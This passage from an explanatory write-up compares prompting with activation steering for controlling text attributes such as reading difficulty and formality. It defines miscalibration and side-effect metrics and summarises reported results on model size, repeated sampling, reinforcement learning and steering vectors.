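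They separate two kinds of error. Miscalibration is the overshoot or shortfall in the requested direction, divided by the requested change. The side effect is the movement in unrequested directions, divided by the total movement. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the rewrite raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side effect is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

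Chang and colleagues saw something close to that example. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder texts, it also made them more formal. Its median side effect over all requests was 0.72, the lowest of any model they tested with a single attempt. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but had nearly as many side effects. Total error was higher for requests that went against a common pairing, such as harder to read but less formal (0.535), than for requests that went with it (0.404).

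More detailed prompts improved calibration but did little to reduce side effects. Generating several versions and keeping the best one did help. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower error with four attempts than GPT-4.1 had with one, but each further doubling of attempts brought only a small gain. Reinforcement learning on a simpler task with two properties cut the total error from 0.30 to 0.12, but the average side effect stayed about the same.

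A prompt for cooking words may likewise make a story chattier, shorter or more domestic. This study used older models and changed reading level rather than theme, so the size of the effect will differ. Its measurement is easy to reuse, since counting sentence length and total length in prompted and unsteered stories takes only a few lines of code.

### Where activation steering is the better choice

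The best practical argument for a vector is that its strength is adjustable, so the user can stop at the last setting where the text still reads well. Yang and colleagues make this argument despite their main result, and add that a vector can produce stronger expression than prompting does. That was clearly true in the smaller model, where A-PSR raised expression by 1.31 and the better prompt raised it by 0.96. In the larger model, the fixed prompt raised expression slightly more than A-PSR did, but it also reduced relevance more.

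Vectors also suit models that follow instructions badly, including pretrained-only models, and targets that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. In long conversations, a vector keeps acting at every token, while a request made at the start loses influence. Braun and colleagues got their best results by using a vector and a prompt together, so the combination is worth plotting as a separate curve in the test.

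Researchers also need vectors to test whether a direction in the activations represents a concept. A prompt can't replace that test, because a prompt about soup will produce text about soup whatever the direction represents. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage". The damage makes this kind of steering less attractive in a product, but researchers can still learn from using it in experiments.
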